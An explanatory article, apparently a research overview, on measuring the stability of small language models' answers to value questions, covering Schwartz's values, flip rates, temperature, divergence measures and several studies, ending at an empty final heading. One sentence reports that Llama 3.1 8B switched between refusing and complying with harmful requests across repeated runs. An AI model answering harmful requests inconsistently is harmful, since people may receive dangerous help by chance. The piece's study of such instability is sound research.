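# How stable are the value judgments of small language models, and what shifts them

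## Small models and questions about values

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on a very large amount of text sets the numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what it writes next. A small language model has up to about ten billion parameters and runs on one consumer graphics card or even a phone, while large models have many tens of billions or more. People ask small models questions that no fact can settle, such as whether a parent should reason with a child or lay down a rule. The same model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, and rewording the question or reordering its options can also change the answer.

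Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) believed their study, *Stick to your Role!*, was the first on value stability in language models. It covered models of many sizes. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on small models, from tests of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Those models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

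### Where small models run

The ten-billion-parameter line is a convention. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one person's requests. In 2025 most models under ten billion parameters met that definition, and the line will presumably move as devices improve. Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models (anyone may download the parameters) that Google launched in April 2026, has versions on both sides of the line. By Google DeepMind's count, the two smallest, E2B and E4B, have 5.1 and 8 billion parameters, and the next has just under 12 billion. Another has 25.2 billion but uses only 3.8 billion at any one step, so it runs almost as fast as a small model, but all of its parameters must still fit in memory.

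Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, describes E2B and E4B running entirely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) presents the family as a basis for on-device agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through other software. Liquid AI, an MIT spinoff, released an even smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, in October 2026. According to ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*, it suits jobs like sorting mail and managing a calendar. By Liquid AI's own figures, this model at least is better at using tools than at difficult reasoning. It beats Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B at calling outside tools correctly, by 71.39 points to 62.83, but loses to it on a test of very hard questions, by 63.37 to 80.40.

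Cost and privacy favour small models. According to the position paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. A bank that runs a model on a desktop computer need not send customer data to a cloud vendor, as PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* points out.

These jobs can involve value judgments even though they don't look much like moral questions. For example, a calendar assistant that has to move either a client call or a family dinner must put one before the other. Agents also repeat the same few tasks with little variation, so unstable judgments mean that two people in the same position get different treatment, quite possibly with nobody monitoring the agent. Du and colleagues also claim that contradictory answers to the same value question erode users' trust, which is plausible,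 but they do not measure it.

Small models cannot always pass questions about values to a larger model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends, roughly, using small models by default and reserving a large model for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgment. But something must first recognise a hard case, and a question about a family dinner is not obviously one. An offline phone also cannot reach a large model.

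### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary, which for Gemma 4 has about 262,000 entries. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this for the next token.

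T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer picks. A higher temperature makes the draw more spread out. If a question has two possible answers, "4" with a score of 2 and "5" with a score of 1, and we ignore all other tokens, then at T = 1 the model answers "4" with a probability of 73% and "5" with 27%. With the same scores, halving the temperature changes the split to 88% and 12%, and doubling it gives 62% and 38%. Google DeepMind recommends T = 1 for every use of Gemma 4, together with two cut-offs that remove unlikely tokens before the draw. The first keeps only the 64 most likely tokens, and the second keeps only as many of those, starting with the most likely, as it takes to reach 95% of the probability.

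Instead of drawing a token at random, a model can use greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score. In principle, the same prompt then always gives the same answer. Rewording the prompt can still change the answer, because new wording alters the scores, and "5" may now score above "4". An answer can therefore change because of the random draw or because of a change in the scores, and each may need its own remedy.

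The order of an answer's parts also matters, because the model computes each token from the text before it. Du and colleagues had their models state a choice first, then a confidence score, then a reason. Since the reason came after the choice, it could not have guided that choice and is better read as text that fits a choice already made.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. A tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it is the kind most people use. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 in both forms. Kovač and colleagues tested several such pairs, including the base version of Mistral-7B and its "Instruct" versions, while all four models that Du and colleagues studied were tuned.

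Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is why so many models on phones and laptops are quantized. kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B* describes an extreme case, a model with about 300 million parameters that takes up 173 megabytes at 4 bits. Its average score over eleven benchmarks fell only from 50 to 49.59 after quantization. But the benchmarks cover subjects like knowledge, programming and mathematics, and an average can stay nearly the same while many individual answers get better or worse, so this result is weak evidence that quantization preserves answers to value questions.

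### Schwartz's ten values

Most of the work on language models described so far tests value judgments using a list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) treats values as mental representations of goals that people need to cope with three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, coordination with others, and the survival of the group. Since everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in all cultures to recognise the values. His original theory has ten values.

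| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The good of the people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping to the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
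| Security | A safe and stable self, circle and society | Conservation |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |

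The ten values form a circle, in roughly the order of the table, with self-direction next to universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, but pursuing a value gets in the way of those on the opposite side. The circle is also a continuum, which Schwartz says can be divided into as many or as few values as is useful, and a later version has nineteen. Researchers can construct a dilemma by choosing values from opposite sides. *Model vs. User* (2026) bases its test conversations on two such conflicts, self-direction against security and universalism against power.

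The theory is influential, but Du and colleagues concede that they might have gotten different results with another system of values or with questions suited to a particular culture.

### A questionnaire item and a scenario

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ40) consists of 40 short descriptions of people. One, about security, describes a man who cares a great deal about his country's safety and thinks the state should look out for dangers at home and abroad. Respondents rate how much this man is like them on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means "not like me at all" and 6 means "very much like me". Of the ratings in between, 2 means "not like me", 3 stands for a slight likeness, 4 means "somewhat like me" and 5 is a plain "like me". The questions are indirect because Schwartz assumes that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else.

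PVQ40 uses several items to measure each value, and even people's answers to the items for one value are not very consistent with each other. A common measure of this consistency, on which 1 is perfect, averages 0.64 for PVQ40 and falls to 0.47 for the weakest value. The measure compares different items, so it does not estimate how often a person would answer the same item differently a second time. It does suggest that a single item is a weak measure of a value.

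PVQ40's questions are not tied to a situation, because Schwartz takes basic values to hold across situations. INVP, the other set of questions in Du and colleagues' study, contains 1,613 everyday scenarios, each offering two actions that serve different values. In one, a boy called Tom plays computer games after school, so he does his homework later and later and sometimes not at all. His parents agree that something must change but disagree about how. The option representing benevolence is to talk with him, find out why this is happening and agree on set times for games and homework. The option representing conformity is a firm rule of no games before homework, with a temporary ban if he breaks it. The model selects the value that should come first and then an action.

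Researchers often infer a model's values from the actions it chooses. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) does this with 1,360 everyday dilemmas. One asks whether a woman should disclose the state of her health. If a model answers that she should, this counts as preferring honesty, courage and other values to privacy and independence.

The inference is weaker than it looks. In a sample run from Du and colleagues, GLM4-9B chose the talk with Tom, and its stated reason was that addressing the root cause works better in the long run than punishment. That is a prediction about what works, and someone who valued obedience above everything could make the same prediction and choose the same action. Benevolence and conformity are also close together on Schwartz's circle, so the Tom scenario is a much milder conflict than power against universalism, and it would not be very surprising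 if the two options came out nearly level.

### Expressed values and held values

When GLM4-9B answers "like me" to the item about national safety, its answer favours security. This is an expressed value, which describes only the answer. A held value would be something lasting in the model that guides its behaviour across situations, as Schwartz supposes values do in people. PVQ40 alone does not justify inferring a held value from an expressed one. Kovač and colleagues point out that the questionnaire's designers had humans in mind and could assume that an unrelated conversation would not drastically change a person's answers. This assumption fails for many language models.

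Much of the interest in the values a model holds is about how it will behave. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that people expect a model's values to give some idea of how it may act, and tests this by comparing its answers to value questions with its ratings of actions in matching scenarios. Even a close match would only connect two kinds of answer, since the model rates the actions without performing them.

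Researchers can measure stability by counting how often a model's answers change, without first deciding whether GLM4-9B, for example, cares about the safety of any country. A perfect stability score would not show that a model holds values, since a program that printed "4" in reply to every item would be completely stable and hold none. Frequent changes are somewhat more informative, because it is hard to see what it would mean for a model to hold a value that comes and goes with the order of the options.

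Some changes, however, are harmless, and some are desirable. If the scenario added that Tom had already broken three agreements about his games, moving from the talk to the firm rule would be a sensible response to new facts. If someone had only swapped the order of the two options, the same move would be a fault. Kovač and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They hold that an instruction to play Gandalf, the wizard from Tolkien's novels, should change the values a model expresses, while an earlier exchange about chess or grammar should not. They allow that this depends on the use. A simulation of many different people needs a model that changes with its role, while an assistant that must resist misuse may work better with the same values in every role. Other cases are less clear. A good counter-argument might justify a change of answer where mere persistence does not, and choosing at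 random between two evenly balanced options is not obviously a mistake. A count of changed answers therefore means little until one has decided, for each kind of change, which new answers are faults and which are proper responses to a changed question.

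## How stability is measured

Du and colleagues mainly studied changes that should not affect the answer to a value question: running the same prompt again, rewording it, misspelling it, or presenting the answer options differently. None of these adds a relevant fact, so a changed answer counts as a fault, and stability can be measured by counting these faults. There are several ways to count them, and the same answers can look very stable on one measure and very unstable on another.

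### Prompts and runs

The four models are Zhipu AI's GLM4-9B-Chat, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model answered the 40 items of the PVQ40 questionnaire and the 1,613 scenarios of INVP. Both draw on Schwartz's theory, which researchers use most often to study the values of language models, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also pairs a questionnaire with scenarios, to compare models' stated values with the ones their choices favour.

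Du and colleagues then made twelve altered versions of every question.

| Alteration | Versions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5 | A larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rewords the prompt |
| Spelling errors | 4 | One, two, three or four words gain a letter, lose a letter, have two neighbouring letters swapped, or have a letter replaced by one next to it on the keyboard |
| Answer options | 3 | The options exchange contents, appear in a different order, or switch between numbers and letters as labels |

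Including the originals, there were 21,489 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of about 215,000 answers per model. Du and colleagues could use the confidence scores, which range from 0 to 1, to check whether a model's confidence correlates with its stability.

A paraphrase that changed the meaning of a question would make a stable model look unstable. To check for this, three undergraduates answered all of PVQ40 and a random sample of 300 INVP scenarios in both the original and the new wording. Their choices agreed 95% of the time on PVQ40 and 90.88% on INVP, so the paraphrases seem to preserve meaning fairly well, though not perfectly.

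The check also gives a rough human benchmark. A model that keeps about 91% of its answers across rewordings of the scenarios is as stable as the students were. The benchmark is rough because Du and colleagues don't report how often the students would have changed their answers if they had seen the same wording twice, so some of the 9% that changed may reflect ordinary wavering.

### The flip rate

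The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model's answer changes at least once in ten runs of the same prompt. This is a very strict measure, because a single different answer counts as a flip.

Suppose a question has two options, and in each run the model independently picks the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. All ten answers are the same if the first option comes up every time, which has probability p^10, or if the second does, which has probability (1 − p)^10. So the chance of at least one change is:

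1 − p^10 − (1 − p)^10

If a model gives its usual answer with probability p on every question, its flip rate is 26% at p = 0.97 and 65% at p = 0.90, even though most people would call a model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten fairly consistent.

The result also depends heavily on the number of runs. Replacing the 10 in the formula with other numbers gives the following chances of a change.

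| Probability of the usual answer | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.97 | 6% | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. Ten identical answers to one question are also weak evidence of stability, since a model with p = 0.97 produces them 74% of the time. The evidence is much stronger when this happens on each of 1,613 questions.

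Another problem is that very different models can have the same flip rate. Suppose two models both have a flip rate of 30% on questions with two options. The first departs from its usual answer about 3.5% of the time on every question. The second is completely stable on 70% of the questions and picks at random on the rest, so it departs from its usual answer 15% of the time overall. But the second model's instability is confined to particular questions, which a developer could find and handle separately.

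In an appendix, Du and colleagues use a more lenient measure for INVP, the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. For a model with p = 0.90, this is about 90%, which is closer to what people usually mean by consistency. With two options, the share cannot fall below 50%. Random answers average about 62%, because one option usually gets more than half of the ten by chance, so 62% is in practice about the lowest score to expect.

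### Altered prompts, free text and persuasion

Du and colleagues use retention rate to measure stability when a prompt is reworded, misspelled or rearranged. They take the majority answer to the original prompt and calculate how often the model gives that same answer to the altered versions. Unlike with flip rate, a higher retention rate means the answers are more stable.

Measured stability depends on whether one compares single answers or majority answers, and the definition Du and colleagues give does not make it entirely clear which they use. Suppose a model gives its majority answer with probability p = 0.90, and a paraphrase has no effect on it. Single answers to the paraphrase will match the original majority only 90% of the time, because each answer is a random draw. If one instead compares the majority of ten answers with the majority of ten others, they will match close to 100%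 of the time. Du and colleagues compare majorities in this way when they break down the results by value. Anyone who compares single answers needs to know how often a fresh run of the original prompt agrees with its own majority. Only a drop below that baseline is an effect of the new wording.

A model's answers may vary less when it chooses from fixed options than when it writes freely, so Du and colleagues also had each model write a text of about five sentences on every question, ten times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, sorted the texts by stance. For INVP, a text could favour one action, favour the other, be neutral or take no stance. For PVQ40, the classes were agreement (corresponding to 5 or 6 on the scale), disagreement (1 or 2), neutrality (3 or 4) and no stance. Stance consistency is the share of questions on which all ten texts fall into the same class.

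Like the flip rate, this is an all-or-nothing measure, so it is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If DeepSeek-R1 misclassified just 3% of texts at random, a model that took the same side every time would score only about 74%. Du and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its labels with those of two other models on 200 texts from each set of questions. Agreement was about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is high, but it leaves room for errors of a few per cent, and the three models may well share some mistakes. Low stance consistency is therefore partly due to the judge's errors, but it is hard to know how much.

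They also calculated how similar the ten texts are in meaning, using a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Such scores tend to reflect the subject more than the side taken. Two texts about Tom's homework can get a high similarity score even if one recommends the talk and the other the ban, so the score is a poor measure of whether the texts take the same stance.

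The last test is a conversation in which a second copy of the model argues against the first copy's answer for up to nine rounds. The first copy may revise its answer after each round. Because both are the same model, the persuader is no more capable than its target. The measure is the cumulative share of questions on which the answer has changed by a given round.

### How the scores can mislead

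On PVQ40, the flip rate treats a move from 5 ("like me") to 4 ("somewhat like me") the same as a move from 6 to 1. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on all 40 items, a flip rate of 100%. The standard deviation of its ten answers to an item, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, was only 0.62 to 0.98 points, depending on the value being measured. Picking among the six options at random would give about 1.7, and splitting the answers evenly between 1 and 6 would give 2.5. GLM4-9B's answers therefore varied by roughly a point while its general position stayed much the same, which for most purposes is far less worrying than the flip rate suggests.

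The persuasion test has the same problem. In one sample conversation, GLM4-9B lowered its rating of the man who cares about national safety from 5 to 4 after one argument. This counts as a changed answer, although both ratings are in the upper half of the scale. Sorting answers into stances helps only partly, because a move from 4 to 5 still counts as a change, even though a move from 5 to 6 no longer does.

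The number of answer options also affects the scores. Suppose a model answers a PVQ40 item with 5 in 60% of runs, 4 in 30% and 6 in 10%. The chance that ten runs include at least one change is over 99%. If the item offered only "like me" and "not like me", and the model sorted the same ratings into these two options, every answer would be "like me" and the chance of a change would be zero.

PVQ40 has six answer options and INVP has two, so comparing their flip rates cannot show on its own that models are less stable when they describe themselves than when they choose an action. Du and colleagues suspected that the number of options mattered and reran INVP with six, with mixed results across the four models. The number of options also affects retention rates. A model that answered at random would retain about half its answers on INVP but only a sixth on PVQ40, so a retention rate of 50% is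 no better than chance on INVP but well above chance on PVQ40.

Perhaps the most serious mistake is to treat a fixed habit as a settled judgment. A model that always picks the second option, regardless of its content, has a flip rate of 0% and looks perfectly consistent. Llama-3-8B leaned towards the second option in INVP. Swapping the options exposes the habit if we match answers by content, because a model that always picks the second option then reverses every choice between two actions and has a retention rate of 0%. Matching answers by position would give the same model a retention rate of 100%.

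Some researchers shuffle the options at random before each question. This prevents a position bias from favouring one value over another on average, but it makes the bias look like randomness. If the order changed between runs, a model that always picks the second option would in effect choose between the values by coin toss, and its flip rate over ten runs would be 99.8%. The same model can therefore get nearly the best or nearly the worst possible score, depending on whether the order stays fixed between runs.

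### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, avoided most of this sampling. Where a model's software allowed it, they read the probability of each option letter as the first token of the answer. One run then gives the whole distribution over the options instead of a single draw from it. They compared these distributions across paraphrases, related questions, languages, and multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same question.

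Their measure is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options, let M be their average, so that M(c) = (P(c) + Q(c))/2 for each option c. Then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ_c P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ_c Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c))

The two sums measure how far P and Q each lie from the average. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. Here are some examples with two options.

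| First wording | Second wording | Divergence | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% | 0.09 | Stays the same |
| 55% / 45% | 45% / 55% | 0.007 | Changes |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.53 | Changes |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1 | Changes |

The divergence correctly ranks the move from 90% to 60% above the move from 55% to 45%. The first is much larger and matters more to users, who would see the less likely answer four times as often as before. Comparing only the most likely answers would count just the move from 55% to 45% as a change.

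Moore and colleagues point out that the divergence also distinguishes two situations that single answers can confuse. A model that is evenly split between "yes" and "no" under both wordings of a question may answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other by chance. A model that is certain of "yes" under one wording and certain of "no" under the other will give the same pair of answers because of the wording. The divergence is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

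To compare more than two distributions, Moore and colleagues find the distribution with the lowest average divergence from all the others and report that average. They put the maximum at about 0.46 for two options and 0.56 for three. These figures match the square root of the formula with natural logarithms, so their scores are not on the 0-to-1 scale of the table above. A score of 0.4 on a two-option question is close to the maximum, though it may look moderate.

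They considered a simpler measure, the entropy of the list of top answers, but found it too crude. It does not reflect how sure the model was of each answer, and it reaches half its maximum when only one answer in nine differs from the rest.

Jensen-Shannon divergence has its own weaknesses. It treats options as unordered, so moving all the probability from 5 to 4 on the PVQ40 scale scores the same as moving it from 5 to 1. It also requires a model that reliably starts its answer with an option letter. Moore and colleagues excluded several smaller models that failed to do so, which limits the measure's use for studying small models. Comparing models with people is also difficult, because a person answers only "yes" or "no" without giving probabilities. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their human participants look less consistent than they are.

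### Comparing whole value profiles

Kovač and colleagues measure the stability of value priorities rather than of individual ratings. A person who rates an item as 4 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday may still care more about benevolence than about power on both days. The study uses two correlations that psychologists use to compare the same people at two points in time, but it compares models across different conversations instead. A model chats with a copy of itself about a joke, a poem, a chess game, a historical battle or a point of grammar, and then answers PVQ40.

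Each conversation yields a score for each of the ten values. The scores are calculated after subtracting the respondent's average over all 40 items, because Schwartz's theory concerns how important a value is relative to the others. If a model answered one point higher on every item after telling a joke, its priorities would count as unchanged.

Ipsative stability concerns a single respondent. One ranks the ten values by their scores in two conversations and correlates the rankings. The usual formula for a rank correlation is:

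r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is how many places a value has moved. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and a complete reversal gives −1. If the top two of the ten values trade places, r is 0.99. If the first and last trade places and the other eight stay put, r falls to 0.02. Small changes in priorities therefore barely lower r, but large ones lower it sharply, which is roughly the opposite of how the flip rate works on PVQ40.

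Rank-order stability is measured across a population of characters. Kovač and colleagues instruct a model to play each of 60 characters from Tolkien's world, or each of 50 famous people. They rank the characters by how strongly they express one value, such as benevolence, then check whether the ranking is the same after a different conversation. Both kinds of stability are averaged over all ten pairs of conversations, and rank-order stability is also averaged over the ten values.

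Rank-order stability can be high when ipsative stability is low, and vice versa. Suppose that telling a joke raises every character's hedonism score by the same large amount. The characters keep their order on hedonism, so rank-order stability is perfect, but hedonism moves up within each profile, so ipsative stability falls. If a model instead stops playing its roles and gives Gandalf and Sauron nearly the same profile in every conversation, ipsative stability is high, but tiny random differences determine the order of the characters, so rank-order stability is close to zero.

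Both correlations can be high even if single answers are unstable. Averaging the three to six items for each value cancels out some of the noise, so a model could change its answer to every item and still rank its values in nearly the same order. When several values have almost equal scores, the correlations can be low even if the answers barely change, because a very small change is enough to reorder the values.

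### Choosing a measure

Someone who deploys a small model often wants to know whether two people who ask the same thing will get the same answer. None of the main measures gives this directly, but it can be calculated. If the model picks one of two options with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% at p = 0.90. The flip rate may be more appropriate for a calendar assistant that handles the same conflict every week, as long as the test has about as many runs as the assistant will have encounters with the conflict.

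| Practical question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Will two users with the same question get the same answer? | Chance that two runs agree |
| Will the answer ever change over repeated use? | Flip rate, with a realistic number of runs |
| By how much do ratings on a scale vary? | Standard deviation of the answers |
| Does rewording a question change the usual answer? | Retention rate, comparing majority answers |
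| Does rewording shift the odds, even if the usual answer stays the same? | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| Is the model just picking a position in the list? | Retention rate after swapping the options, matched by content |
| Does written advice always take the same side? | Stance consistency |
| Does the model give way when someone argues with it? | Share of answers changed by each round |
| Do its priorities among values survive a change of topic? | Ipsative stability |
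| Do simulated people stay different from each other in the same ways? | Rank-order stability |

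## Repeated runs and sampling settings

Running exactly the same prompt ten times separated the four models sharply. The table gives the flip rates that Du and colleagues found.

| Model | PVQ40 | INVP, choice of value | INVP, choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 34.1% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

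On PVQ40, 77.5% is 31 of the 40 items and 52.5% is 21. On INVP, 34.1% is about 550 of the 1,613 scenarios. The two INVP columns are similar because the prompt asks for a value first and then for an action based on it, so a model that gives the same value each time will usually give the same action. GLM4-9B's 100% and Mistral-7B's 0% on PVQ40 recurred on all twelve altered versions of the questionnaire, so neither result is specific to one prompt.

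Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B changed their PVQ40 ratings often but not by much. The typical spread of Llama-3-8B's ten ratings ranged from 0.10 points for benevolence to 0.64 for power and achievement. The values a model rated highest were not always its most stable. Qwen2.5-7B rated hedonism and self-direction highest, but its ratings also varied most on those two.

A model's stated confidence is nearly useless for warning users about unstable answers. GLM4-9B's average stated confidence was 0.77 on PVQ40, where its answer changed on every item, and 0.80 on INVP, where its answers never changed. Mistral-7B's stated confidence was zero on eight PVQ40 items, yet it gave the same answer to each of them ten times. On the original prompts, the correlations Du and colleagues could calculate between confidence and stability lay between −0.36 and 0.30.

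### Worst on one test and best on the other

GLM4-9B has the highest flip rate on PVQ40 and the lowest, zero, on INVP. It never departed from its usual choice of value in 16,130 INVP answers, so its average rate of departure was probably below 1 in 5,000. On PVQ40, a change on all 40 items would be unlikely unless the model gave its usual rating in less than about 77% of runs on a typical item.

The number of options explains part of this. When Du and colleagues expanded INVP from two options to six, GLM4-9B's flip rate for values rose from 0% to 56.7%. One of the added options was a higher probability of choosing the first value than the second. A model that leans towards the first value can switch to this option without changing which value it prefers, much as it can move from "like me" to "somewhat like me" on PVQ40. So GLM4-9B may be very reliable about which value it prefers but not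 about how strongly it prefers it, which would fit both of its scores.

Mistral-7B hardly changed its answers on either test, so having six options does not by itself make a model unstable. Stability depends on how a model spreads its probability over neighbouring options. The content of the questions may matter too. An INVP scenario describes a situation and two detailed actions, and the details may clearly favour one of them. PVQ40 asks a model how much a person is like it, and little in the model's situation makes 5 a better answer than 4.

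Sampling settings may account for some of the differences between the models. Du and colleagues do not report a temperature or mention a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. Open models usually come with default settings, which differ between models. If the study used these defaults, the four models ran under different conditions, and Mistral-7B's stability may be due as much to its settings as to its scores. Greedy decoding is not a very likely explanation, because Mistral-7B's free-text answers varied from run to run, but the settings could have differed between tasks.

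A cut-off could also make a moderately stable model perfectly stable. If the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 80% of the probability, an option with 81% is the only one left, and the model picks it every time. With such a cut-off, GLM4-9B could get its zero on INVP from option scores that are much less one-sided than the zero suggests.

### Temperature and a single answer

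If two options differ in score by g and all other tokens are negligible, the formula for token probabilities reduces to the following probability for the favoured option:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Only the ratio of the gap g to the temperature T matters, so halving T has the same effect as doubling g. With a gap of 1.0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 cuts the chance of at least one change in ten runs from about 96% to 6.5%. Each cell in the next table gives the probability of the favoured answer, then the chance of at least one change in ten runs.

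| Score gap | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5%; 99.8% | 55%; 99.7% | 62%; 99% |
| 1.0 | 73%; 96% | 88%; 72% | 99.3%; 6.5% |
| 3.0 | 95%; 38% | 99.8%; 2.4% | almost 100%; almost 0% |

A model with a gap of 1.0 on every question could therefore have nearly the highest flip rate in Du and colleagues' study or one of the lowest, depending only on a setting the paper does not report. This is a serious limitation when judging which of the four models is most stable. It matters less when comparing GLM4-9B's two scores, if both tests used the same settings.

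Lowering the temperature prevents the most changes when the gap between the options is moderate. When the options are almost tied, a change within ten runs is nearly certain even at T = 0.2. A cut-off can remove the less likely answer entirely. With a gap of 3.0 at T = 1, the favoured answer has just over 95% of the probability, so a 95% cut-off leaves only that answer, and the chance of a change within ten runs drops from 38% to zero.

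These calculations assume that sampling randomness affects only the token that gives the answer. This is nearly true for Du and colleagues' format, in which the response starts with the choice. If a model reasons before it answers, a randomly sampled early token can change the reasoning, so the stability of the answer no longer depends on a single gap.

Temperature had a similar effect on how models respond to harmful requests. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that over five runs, Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing, partly complying and complying on 5.1% of prompts at T = 0 and 23.6% at T = 1.

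### Averages and rankings

Other evidence suggests that temperature has little effect. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave language models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible actions. Half set religious against secular values, and half set obedience against personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its answers that fall on one side, such as the secular one. Eleven of the models, most of them offered as online services, were tested at T = 0, with at least 30 runs per scenario, and again at the temperature their developers recommend. None of the eleven scores changed significantly, and the mean rank correlation between the two orderings of the models was 0.925.

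The ranking of models can stay the same even when their individual answers are very unstable. Suppose one model favours the secular action in 70 of 100 scenarios and another in 60, and both have a score gap of 1.0 on every scenario. At T = 0 they score 70% and 60%. At T = 1 each gives its favoured answer only 73% of the time, and their expected scores are 59% and 55%. Both scores move towards 50%, with departures in one direction partly cancelling those in the other. The order stays the same, although the flip rate over ten runs rises from 0% to 96%.

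An average over many questions can stay stable under random sampling even when the individual answers change. A benchmark that ranks models may therefore be fairly robust to temperature, but a person who asks one model one question gets a single sample, without any averaging to reduce the randomness. The result from Didenko and colleagues is reassuring for people who compare models, but it is not evidence that a calendar assistant will treat two families alike.

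Rankings are also easier to preserve when the models are far apart. In GYROval, the share of answers on the counted side ranged from about 55% to 84%. In the example above, the gap between the two models shrank from 10 points to less than 5. If they had started 1 point apart, they could easily have ended up in the wrong order after a modest number of runs.

### Greedy decoding against sampling

Rankings changed in Libovický (2026), *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. Libovický gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values and beliefs, and measured how close their answers came to the average answers of people in several countries. Two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are also in Du and colleagues' study. Each model answered once with greedy decoding and many times with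 sampling at T = 0.7 and top-p = 0.9. It either gave only a number or reasoned before giving one.

The table shows the mean squared difference from the average American answers, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower figures mean closer agreement.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
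| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Every model's answers were further from Americans' answers with greedy decoding than with sampling. For scale, the difference between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and the difference between Germany and Iran is 0.069. With reasoning, Mistral 7B is about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other when sampling is used, but more than twice as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians when decoding is greedy. The choice of decoding method alone could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about the values Mistral 7B expresses.

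The order of the models also changed. When the models gave only a number, Qwen2.5-7B was the closest to Americans with greedy decoding and the furthest with sampling, though only by 0.001. The rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.4, far below GYROval's 0.925, but this figure is very rough because it comes from only four models.

The two results differ partly because they use different scores. GYROval counts how often a model takes one side, and random departures to either side tend to cancel out. The other score, distance from a human average, also depends on how extreme the answers are. A greedy answer is always a whole number on the scale, sometimes at one end, while an average over many people usually lies in the middle. Averaging a model's sampled answers before comparing them with people's moves the model's figures towards the middle too, so some of the improvement with sampling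 may come from the averaging.

Libovický measured how close models' answers were to people's, not how consistent they were across repeated runs, so his figures cannot be compared with flip rates. They do show that the choice of decoding method affects the measured values. A claim that a small model "expresses Western values" is therefore incomplete without the sampling settings.

### Why T = 0 does not settle the matter

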